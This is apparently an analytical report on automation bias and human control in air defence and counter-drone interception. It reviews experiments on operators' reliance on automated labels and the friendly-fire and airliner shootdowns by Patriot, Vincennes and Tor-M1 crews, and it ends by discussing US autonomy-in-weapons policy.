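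Every way of giving people more time to decide lets some attackers through, unless the defenders pay for more radars, crews and interceptors. If a commander requires human review of every target and ten arrive in a minute, two operators can review at most eight, and the other two get through. This does no harm if both are foam decoys, but if one is carrying a warhead towards a block of flats, the commander will have to explain why no interceptor was launched.

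## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes: experiments on automation bias

Even two minutes and a live camera picture don't help an operator who accepts the label on the screen without checking it. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as approving an attack on a helicopter that the software has labelled as a Shahed. An error of omission is missing something because the machine didn't flag it, such as a drone that the software has labelled as a bird. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's correct advice, which may let a warhead through.

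When the software attacks unless the operator vetoes it, errors of omission (failing to act) and commission (following wrong advice) are hard to tell apart. If the software mistakes a helicopter for a Shahed drone and starts the attack, the operator follows the wrong advice by failing to act.

### Early experiments

The best-known early experiments used simulated flying. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer to monitor the aircraft for them with people who didn't. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

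Eighty students spent a little over an hour using a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. For half of them, a computer announced these events and recommended a response. It handled 88 of 100 events correctly. Six times it failed to announce an event, and six times it gave a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted.

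The experimenters had told these students that the computer could be wrong and that the instruments never were. Even so, the students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, while students without a computer missed an average of 0.18 of them. Those with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 percent followed all six.

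The computer still improved the overall result. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But the higher score was almost exactly what the computer scored by itself. An interceptor crew that performed the same way would identify targets no better than the software alone, even though a person would be recorded as approving every attack.

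These students underestimated the computer's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who said the computer let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Later experiments suggest that people come to follow wrong advice in three ways. They may not check all the other information, they may check it but discount it, or they may look directly at a contradictory reading without taking it in. The third is hard to audit, because an auditor can tell from a log that the operator opened the camera view, but not whether they noticed a helicopter in it.

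Researchers found signs of the same bias in weapons control when they tested a simple decision aid for redirecting the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles in flight, a task that requires urgent decisions. More automation didn't necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

### West Point cadets and an AI adviser

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used a task closer to an air-defence operator's. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

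Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practiced for five rounds with feedback and no time limit, then judged ten aircraft with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right.

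The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all analysed trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate of such switches when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer, as a share of all analysed trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

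The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are low partly because they include trials with correct advice, which couldn't mislead anybody. The predicted rates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent come from a statistical model of the trials with wrong advice. Their 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

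All these rates count only the cases in which cadets changed their minds. They leave out cases in which a cadet had already mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy and the AI then made the same mistake. Such shared errors would be common in an air-defence post, because a poor picture can mislead both the operator and the software.

#### Did people really reject so much good advice?

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that people were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The 45 percent figure is probably inflated. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the same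 answer after seeing that the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. Only about half of the advice was correct, so the figure could not have exceeded about 50 percent.

A fairer measure counts only the cases where the person and the machine disagree. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks on a drone's systems, uses two such measures: how often people who were wrong accept a correct suggestion, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the suggestion is wrong.

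Assuming the cadets' first answers were about as accurate as in practice, we estimate that they kept a correct answer about 90 percent of the time and accepted roughly half of the corrections that would have helped them. The second estimate is very uncertain because it rests on about 30 changed answers. If it is roughly right, the cadets resisted bad advice well but also rejected much of the useful advice.

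#### Why the cadets did better

The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, since all cadets learn about AI and about making decisions with serious consequences. But the cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than chance with two possible answers, and it makes sense for someone who is guessing to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

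The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but knowledge of AI didn't predict errors in the statistical model either, so the study can't show which part of a cadet's background helped. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part, for a tiny course bonus, so keen cadets may be overrepresented. The surveys were also three years apart, so some of the difference between the cadets and the public could reflect what everyone had learned about AI in the meantime.

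### Does knowing about AI help?

The public sample came from a survey of 9,000 adults described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The paper relates this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

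The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks, because it includes every change of answer, even those from wrong to right. A 25 percent switching rate could be better than 16 percent if most of the switches were corrections. The expert end of the curve also represents few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 got both quiz questions about AI completely right. An army shouldn't use the curve to pick its interceptor operators.

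Skill at the task was also related to switching. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for people with a perfect practice score. Teaching operators what a Shahed, a helicopter and a crop-sprayer look like on their own sensors may help at least as much as a course on AI, though a correlation in a survey can't prove it.

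People in the survey were most easily persuaded by a human analyst described as extensively tested. When the adviser was described as still in testing, they switched more often on the AI's advice than on the analyst's. If crews trust unfinished software as readily, they are likely to rely on it too much during trials, when it makes most of its mistakes.

### When the machine is nearly always right

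Skitka's students followed about 65 percent of the wrong recommendations, while the cadets followed about 8 percent. In the stadium example, where the software flagged 20 harmless objects, an operator would approve attacks on 13 of them at the students' rate. At the cadets' rate, the operator would approve attacks on about two, plus any they had independently misidentified.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. The cadets had only one task. They gave an answer before seeing the advice, which was wrong half the time, and saw that answer again before making a final choice. The students had several tasks at once, received the computer's recommendation first, and knew from experience that it was usually right. An operator in a busy air-defence post is in much the same position as the students.

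Wrong labels would also be far rarer in service than in any of these experiments. In the illustrative mass raid, the software mislabelled two of 893 flagged tracks. At that rate, an operator who reviewed 20 flagged tracks a night would see a wrong label about once every three weeks. Operators get into the habit of accepting labels because the labels are usually right.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Less accurate software wouldn't be safer, though. Suppose one program mislabels 2 tracks in 100 and its operator catches a quarter of the mistakes, leaving 1.5 wrong attacks. If another mislabels 10 in 100 and its more alert operator catches three quarters, 2.5 remain. Better software usually reduces total mistakes but makes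 the operator less useful as a check on them.

Knowing a system well doesn't prevent people from relying too much on it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot software in 2016 and became so comfortable that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls. He admitted afterwards that this was "not a recommended use". Organisations can also write deference to the machine into their procedures, as the US Army did with its Patriot missiles (see the next section).

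Long shifts add to the problem. Research that began with radar operators in the Second World War has repeatedly shown that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as the watch goes on. In visual searches, people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The experiments in this section are poor guides to a night shift because the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the longest session lasted about two hours, including instructions. None of them tested whether a person who had monitored a reliable system all night would notice a single wrong label.

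The West Point study couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people miss something that the AI failed to flag, because participants in rounds without advice gave one answer and moved on. For interceptor crews, the best evidence on such errors is still Skitka's experiment with students.

### Tests with military pilots

Two studies from 2025 used people with more relevant experience. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports an experiment at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. In it, 17 serving aviators, with almost 2,200 flight hours each on average, managed four simulated tasks at once. They could hand a task to the automation themselves or accept an on-screen prompt to do so.

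Participants used the automation about equally whether it was 70 or 90 percent reliable. Their stated trust in it didn't predict how much they used it, so a trust questionnaire would be a bad way to find out whether an interceptor crew checks the machine's labels. Using the automation improved participants' scores but didn't make the work feel easier.

The aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when they felt their workload was high. This is a bad sign for interceptor systems that prompt the operator for approval, since most prompts will arrive during a raid. However, they were accepting help with a task, which is different from accepting a wrong identification. The study was also small, and the trials lasted about five minutes, which gave the aviators little time to work out how reliable the automation was.

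The second study came closer to the problem an interceptor operator faces with fused sensor data. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 14 pilots with military backgrounds and 14 novices in an F-16 simulator. Both researchers work for CAE USA, a training and simulation company. Each participant directed four drones in missions to find and destroy enemy air defences. Software combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score for each of five tracks, and participants were supposed to treat any track scoring above 80 percent as a real target rather than a decoy.

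In some missions, most or all of the scores were wrong. Participants followed fewer recommendations in these missions, so they had evidently noticed a problem. But even though they could check the scores against data from the individual drones, they still identified significantly fewer tracks correctly than when the scores were mostly right.

First impressions also lasted through a mission, though each new mission largely reset participants' trust. After each decision, a report told the participant whether it had been right. Trust stayed high when a mission began with three good scores and ended with two bad ones, and it stayed low when a mission began with three bad scores, even after the scores improved. An interceptor crew could similarly keep trusting the system after a good first hour even when its performance drops, for example when fog comes in and makes the camera's results less reliable.

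Neither study shows that experience protects people from automation bias. Wrong AI recommendations have made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms, and one study found that experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation didn't announce. No published experiment appears to have measured how often working counter-drone operators catch a wrong label.

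### Which remedies work

#### Training

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the computer's recommendations, told another that they must, and taught a third about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Of six wrong recommendations, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. The training therefore reduced these errors by about a third compared with the first group, but the trained group still followed more than 40 percent of the wrong recommendations.

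The training had no significant effect on omissions. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whatever the experimenters had told them. This makes sense, because people can check a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, but nothing prompts them to look for an unannounced event.

Adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation didn't reduce either kind of error. Adding a second crew member didn't either, although both people were responsible for monitoring. The second person also had to solve multiplication problems, much as an officer might have to handle radio calls and paperwork. Requiring two people to approve each interception may therefore help little if both look at the same label. It would be more likely to help if the second person looked only at the camera picture or the flight plans.

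Trainers can also insert deliberate errors into drills. Experiments suggest that seeing automation fail changes people's behaviour more than a run of correct results does, so a few wrong labels could have a large effect. Too many could make crews overly distrustful. Scielzo and Lin's participants stayed distrustful after a bad start, and a crew that begins every drill with three false Shahed labels may learn to hesitate over real Shaheds. Trainers would do better to scatter the errors unpredictably among plenty of correct labels.

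#### Judging before seeing the label

It makes sense to ask operators for their own judgment before they see the machine's label, because they can't copy a label they haven't seen. The West Point study doesn't show how much difference this made, because every participant judged first.

Making a first judgment before seeing the machine's label takes time. Participants had 7 to 10 seconds for it, which is most or all of the decision window for a quadcopter detected a kilometre away, but less than a tenth of the two minutes available for a Shahed at 185 km/h. The console would have to show the camera picture without the label, and the picture would have to be good enough to judge. In a raid, the crew could make these first judgments for a sample of tracks, or only for those near a hospital or a flight route.

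#### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score can mislead operators as much as a plain label can, as the wrong scores did in Scielzo and Lin's experiment. Knowing how well the software did in tests may be more useful to operators. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the matched members of the public. Trained crews may therefore make good use of honest test results if they get results for their own site and weather.

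Explanations have a mixed record. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite in the West Point paper, the most effective designs make people question the machine's output and check it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Doroftei and colleagues recommend letting counter-drone operators open the relevant sensor view with a single action and grouping the main evidence for each track in one compact display. Both changes would make checking faster. An experiment would need to test whether operators would then catch more wrong labels, since Scielzo and Lin's participants could also open the underlying data.

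#### Doing the task by hand

One flight simulation supports temporarily returning automated tasks to people from time to time. Participants who monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes in the middle of a session later caught significantly more automation errors than those whose monitoring was automated throughout. On a quiet night, an interceptor crew could similarly switch off the software's labels and identify tracks themselves for ten minutes. They couldn't spare that time during a raid, so the benefit would have to last until one began.

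## What went wrong in earlier air defence: Patriot, Vincennes and Flight 752

Air-defence crews have made decisions similar to those in experiments, but with real missiles, and people have died when the crews were wrong. Official inquiries have reconstructed some of the worst cases in detail. The American Patriot crews who shot down friendly jets in 2003 believed a wrong label from their software. The crew of the US cruiser Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, had largely correct data on their consoles but believed something that contradicted it. Less is certain about the Iranian crew who shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

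### Patriot, 2003: a wrong label and one minute

Patriot is a US Army system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, which its software classifies by how they fly and shows as symbols on a screen. A person orders each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. These missiles home in on radars, so the battery's crew thought they were about to be hit. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically (identification friend or foe, or IFF), got no reply and fired, killing both airmen on the jet.

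The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they followed the rules of engagement. The problem began much earlier, when the software was programmed to recognise the many anti-radiation missiles found worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have. The criteria were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them.

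The Tornado didn't answer because its IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply. The crew had no cockpit warning of such a failure, so they could not use the procedure for flying without IFF. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during its mission. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though without power, the Tornado's IFF might not have answered in that mode either.

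The Patriot crew could have checked very little else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture. Their best check was to wait, because the Tornado's path was changing and the board thought the system would probably have reclassified it if they had held their fire. But their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms.

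The American investigation also cleared the crew of negligence. They had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Eleven days after the Tornado, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If all three relied on the same faulty classification, their agreement was not an independent check. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar also locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot attacked and destroyed the battery.

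#### A problem the Army knew about

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory said 18 percent of Patriot's engagements were attacks on friendly aircraft and called that rate unacceptable. The figure is very imprecise because it is based on two of 11 engagements. If those 11 were a random sample, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The figure also doesn't show how many friendly aircraft flew past Patriot batteries safely.

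The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that the misclassifications were "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled why nobody had fixed the problem, as Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reported. According to SpaceNews, the panel thought that the Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. It also criticised the poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

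According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied. Relying on automation makes more sense against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, but it is dangerous when most of the objects on the screen are friendly jets.

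The Army's first remedy was to require Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before firing. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, as saying that this decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask.

### Vincennes, 1988: correct data and a wrong belief

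On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian boats at the time. About seven minutes after takeoff, two of the ship's missiles hit the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board.

The USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the system's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

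| Time (UTC) | What the tapes recorded | What happened on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km away, climbing, transponder code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 63 km, 1,900 m, still only code 6760 | The identification supervisor announces a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 54 km, 2,100 m | Somebody jumps up and calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft; the captain raises a hand to acknowledge this |
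| 06:52 | 37 km, 3,000 m | The aircraft reaches the distance at which the captain had planned to fire, but he waits |
| 06:53 | 30 km, 3,400 m | The captain's air-warfare adviser hears repeated reports that it is losing height |
| 06:54 | 19 km, 3,900 m, still climbing | The missiles launch; one operator later remembers an altitude of 2,400 m |

The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers spent most of the time before that dealing with the boats and a jammed gun. The ship was turning so hard to keep its other gun pointed at the boats that books and equipment fell off the consoles.

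A less censored copy of the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* records that Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, that the missiles launched 17 seconds later, and that they hit 21 seconds after that.

#### How an airliner became a diving fighter

The first mistake was attributing a military code to the airliner. The identification supervisor had a device that queried the transponders of aircraft within a chosen area. He selected the airliner as it took off, then left the device pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried its signal to the ship. The code matched one that Iranian F-14s used. Aegis never attached this code to the airliner's track, but the supervisor did, and announced it to everyone on the voice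 circuit.

The second mistake was believing that the aircraft was descending. One officer kept reporting that it was losing height, and the captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without looking at the display in front of him, which showed the aircraft climbing. The large screens Rogers was using could not show altitude in real time. The adviser said afterwards that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable.

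Nobody has fully explained why the officer reported a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was sure an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously made the data fit. The investigators also thought he might have called out the falling distance and listeners mistook it for the altitude. Bode and Watts instead point to the track numbers in Aegis. The system had changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 and reused the old number for a US Navy jet. The US Department of Defense inquiry found no such mix-up on the data link between the ships, but its timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch, when that track was 200 km away. The mix-up therefore remains a possible explanation, though the timeline doesn't prove that anyone read out the wrong aircraft's altitude.

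The crew warned the aircraft nine times on military and civilian distress frequencies and got no answer. They could infer little from the silence, because an airline crew might not be listening or might not realise that the warning was for them. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor also looked for the flight in the published timetable but didn't find it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. The crew could have corrected their altitude error by reading a number on a console.

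The frigate Sides, about 30 km away, did not fire. This is weaker evidence than is often assumed that a crew without Aegis read the same data correctly. Two people on the Sides recalled identifying the aircraft as an Iranian pilgrim flight and telling an officer, who did not remember hearing this. Their captain dismissed the threat for other reasons, including the aircraft's path relative to his ship and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Neither of these required him to know what the aircraft was.

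#### Did Aegis identify the airliner as civilian?

Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 study for the Washington research centre CSET, write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as a civilian one climbing after take-off. Other accounts say the same. The inquiry supports the claim that the aircraft was climbing, but not the claim that Aegis identified it as civilian.

Aegis could not have made this identification. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his comments on the inquiry that the system was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft being tracked". Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The airport tower had assigned code 6760 to the flight, but military aircraft can also use that code's transponder mode, so the data were consistent with an airliner but did not prove that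 it was one.

On the Vincennes, the crew supplied every identification of the aircraft. An operator entered "assumed enemy", the supervisor announced an F-14, and another operator then attached the tag "F-14" to the track on the large display. From then on, the captain could see the mistaken tag on the same screen as the radar data.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought correct information would probably have changed nothing, because the track would still have had its original "assumed hostile" label and an attacker could also have been climbing.

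Crowe was defending the captain, but his argument points to a problem with the label. If a track counts as hostile until somebody proves otherwise, missing information always counts against it. The airliner's crew could not prove that they were harmless, and they may not have known that anyone was asking them to.

The false account also persisted after the shootdown. At 07:19 the Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14, and a later message that day repeated that the aircraft had been descending. Crowe told the public that it had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the inquiry contradicted both claims. Without the tapes, the crew's shared memory might have become the official account. But the tapes did not show investigators what Rogers and his two main advisers had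 called up on their consoles.

### Flight 752, 2020: no answer from headquarters

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran attacked two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, an Iranian Tor-M1 air-defence vehicle fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran. All 176 people on board died. An Iranian official first called a missile strike scientifically impossible, but three days after the crash Iran admitted that its forces had shot the airliner down by mistake and that the airliner had been flying normally.

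The crew's reasons are much less certain, because the main account comes from the force that fired. According to Bode and Watts, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards said that air-defence units had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles, and that the operator mistook the airliner for one. The operator sought a superior's authorisation, but jamming or heavy network traffic blocked the message. With about ten seconds to decide, the operator fired. Iran later said that the crew had moved their vehicle without properly realigning its radar, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction.

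It is also unclear how much of the attack the Tor-M1 carried out without human control. The system can automatically attack anything that its IFF does not recognise as friendly. Bode and Watts think a person was in control, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have misclassified it. Their argument is plausible but not conclusive, because Patriot's software misclassified a landing jet as an anti-radiation missile, and a misaligned radar could have given the Tor-M1's software wrong data.

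The crew could in principle have noticed the aircraft's speed, altitude and position in a civilian air corridor. Other units would have had a list of departures, but a Tor-M1 usually works alone, without a connection to the national radar network. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had been nearly as isolated, and apparently so had the crew of the Buk launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people.

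If Hajizadeh's account is right, Flight 752 is a real example of the lost-link problem. The procedure required the crew to get confirmation from their superiors before firing, but the system let them fire without it, and they did so when no answer came. Software that required the confirmation would have enforced the rule.

### What 28 systems and a few disasters can show

Bode and Watts, who study politics and international relations, use these accidents to argue that automation has made human control over air defence increasingly meaningless. They say that in specific attacks, the system's speed, the complexity of the task and the demands on operators leave people unable to deliberate. They add that over the decades, engineers have automated one task after another, so operators who once ran the system now mostly watch it. Because armed forces have accepted each step, they worry that a minimal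 human role has become an unspoken standard, which weakens efforts to write a stricter one into international law.

To reach this conclusion, they first catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have used: 11 short-range systems, 11 that defend a wider area and six against ballistic missiles. For each one, they described what the software does and how upgrades changed it. Where they could, they also recorded its response time and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of how much is left for a person to do. Several short-range systems take about six seconds from detecting a target to attacking it in automatic mode. They then studied the human role in accidents involving four systems: Aegis, Patriot, Buk and Tor-M1.

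The catalogue relies on public information, including manufacturers' marketing. The researchers acknowledge that many capabilities are secret, that sources use "autonomous" to mean different things, and that the rules under which crews operate are rarely public. The missing rules matter a lot because response time depends on the mode the crew uses. A machine can respond in six seconds in automatic mode, but an operator in manual mode may take a minute, and the crew of the Vincennes had several minutes.

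The accidents are good evidence of how human control fails, but not of how often, because Bode and Watts chose them for being prominent failures. Suppose that over many years a system's software mislabels 100 friendly aircraft and its crews refuse to fire at 95 of them. Investigators would study the other five, and human control would have failed in every one. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would also need to know about the 95, but armed forces rarely publish cases in which an operator checked again and didn't fire. To show that automation had made matters worse, researchers would also need to compare these systems with less automated ones.

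The Vincennes fits the argument less well than Patriot does. Delegating more to the machine might have saved the airliner, because the recorded data were more accurate than the crew's beliefs. Bode and Watts attribute the disaster to the complexity of working with such a system, and the separate displays and changing track numbers support that explanation. But that problem calls for a clearer console, whereas Patriot needed tighter criteria and operators willing to doubt them.

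Bode and Watts propose requirements for operators that largely match the conditions listed earlier: understanding the system, knowing the situation and being able to scrutinise the machine's choice. The Patriot crew lacked all three to some degree. The Vincennes crew could have scrutinised the data, but stress and trust in colleagues kept them from doing so.

### Similar machines, different habits

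Kahn and colleagues look for the cause in organisations more than in technology. Patriot and Aegis offer much the same options, but the US Army and Navy chose differently among them. In both systems, a person can identify each track by hand or let the software do it, and can order each launch or let the system fire by itself.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the Army's training favoured rote drills over judgment. In the Navy, several officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Navy training also warns that the equipment can fail and stresses the crew's responsibility. Kahn and colleagues call the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human.

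Patriot's shootdowns support the view that a system's official mode reveals little about who is in control. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. Officially, this was "human in the loop", but the operators had learned to defer to the software.

The comparison can't show that habits explain everything, because it covers only two services and a handful of accidents, and the services had different jobs. Army crews expected ballistic missiles, which justified much of their automation, while a ship's crew has to sort through ordinary air traffic. The Navy's approach also failed to prevent by far the deadlier accident.

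One reason may be that distrust of a machine does not make people slower to fire. A Navy manual from 1991, three years after Flight 655 was shot down, warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises sending aircraft to look at a contact that doesn't answer. If time is short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", according to the passage quoted by Kahn and colleagues. A crew trained this way knows that a missing reply may mean nothing, but still has to treat it as a sign of danger when time is short.

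### What carries over to interceptor drones

The problem of relying on missing replies also applies directly to interceptor drones. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in 100 fails to answer an IFF query and hostile drones never answer. If 500 friendly flights cross an area for every hostile drone, a crew will encounter five silent friendly aircraft for each hostile drone. Silence is much better evidence in a mass raid, as are the software's flags. A commander who makes "no identification signal" a criterion for attack should know which situation applies that night.

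Patriot's broad criteria also show a risk in preset limits on target type. A definition of a Shahed that covers every variant Russia might build will miss fewer Shaheds, but it will also match more light aircraft and friendly drones. Before using it, the crew could test it on recordings of ordinary local air traffic, including take-offs and landings, and count how many harmless aircraft it would have flagged.

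Both official inquiries also support connecting crews to more information than their own radar provides. A small interceptor team with one radar and a tablet could easily be as isolated as the crew in Kuwait. Better coordination might have saved the border agency's drone that the US military shot down in Texas. The screen should also show whether an object is climbing or descending, as Crowe suggested after the Vincennes, so that nobody has to work it out from a series of numbers or depend on a colleague's voice.

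Other features of these accidents apply less well to interceptor drones. Flight 655 was flying at about 700 km/h, so an interceptor with a top speed of 300 km/h could not have caught it from behind. Helicopters, light aircraft, other drones and airliners close to a runway are in more danger. Interceptor operators may also be under less personal threat. The crews of the Patriot battery and the Vincennes believed that something was about to hit them, whereas an operator controlling an interceptor from another city can hesitate without endangering themselves.

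The low price of interceptor drones, however, gives crews much less financial reason to hesitate before launching one than before firing a Patriot missile. Crews also launch interceptors far more often. If they launched 5,000 a month and chose wrong targets at one-hundredth of the rate per launch of Patriot crews in 2003, they would still attack about nine wrong objects a month. Most would probably be birds, balloons or friendly drones, but an error rate that seems tiny for a missile battery may be too high for interceptors.

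Being able to recall the interceptor might have helped in one of the two well-documented cases. The Tornado was changing course, and Patriot's software would probably have corrected its label for the aircraft, so a slower weapon might have given the crew time to see the new symbol and cancel. The crew of the Vincennes would have had no reason to cancel. Twenty-five minutes after the launch, they still believed they had shot down an F-14. A recallable weapon would have helped them only if it had sent back evidence against that belief, such as a picture of an Airbus, to someone who had time to look at it.

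## Military rules on human judgment and who answers for an error

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had followed the rules of engagement, so following the rules does not guarantee a correct decision. Rules still determine how much human involvement armed forces must build into an interceptor system and affect who has to answer for a mistake.

The main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a US government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.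 The primer adds that human judgment means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control.

The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander who sets an interceptor battery's area, hours and target type the evening before could satisfy it.

The directive sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that attack with nobody in the loop, but officials sometimes make the policy sound stricter. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may describe what the armed forces do in practice.

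### Which interceptors count as autonomous

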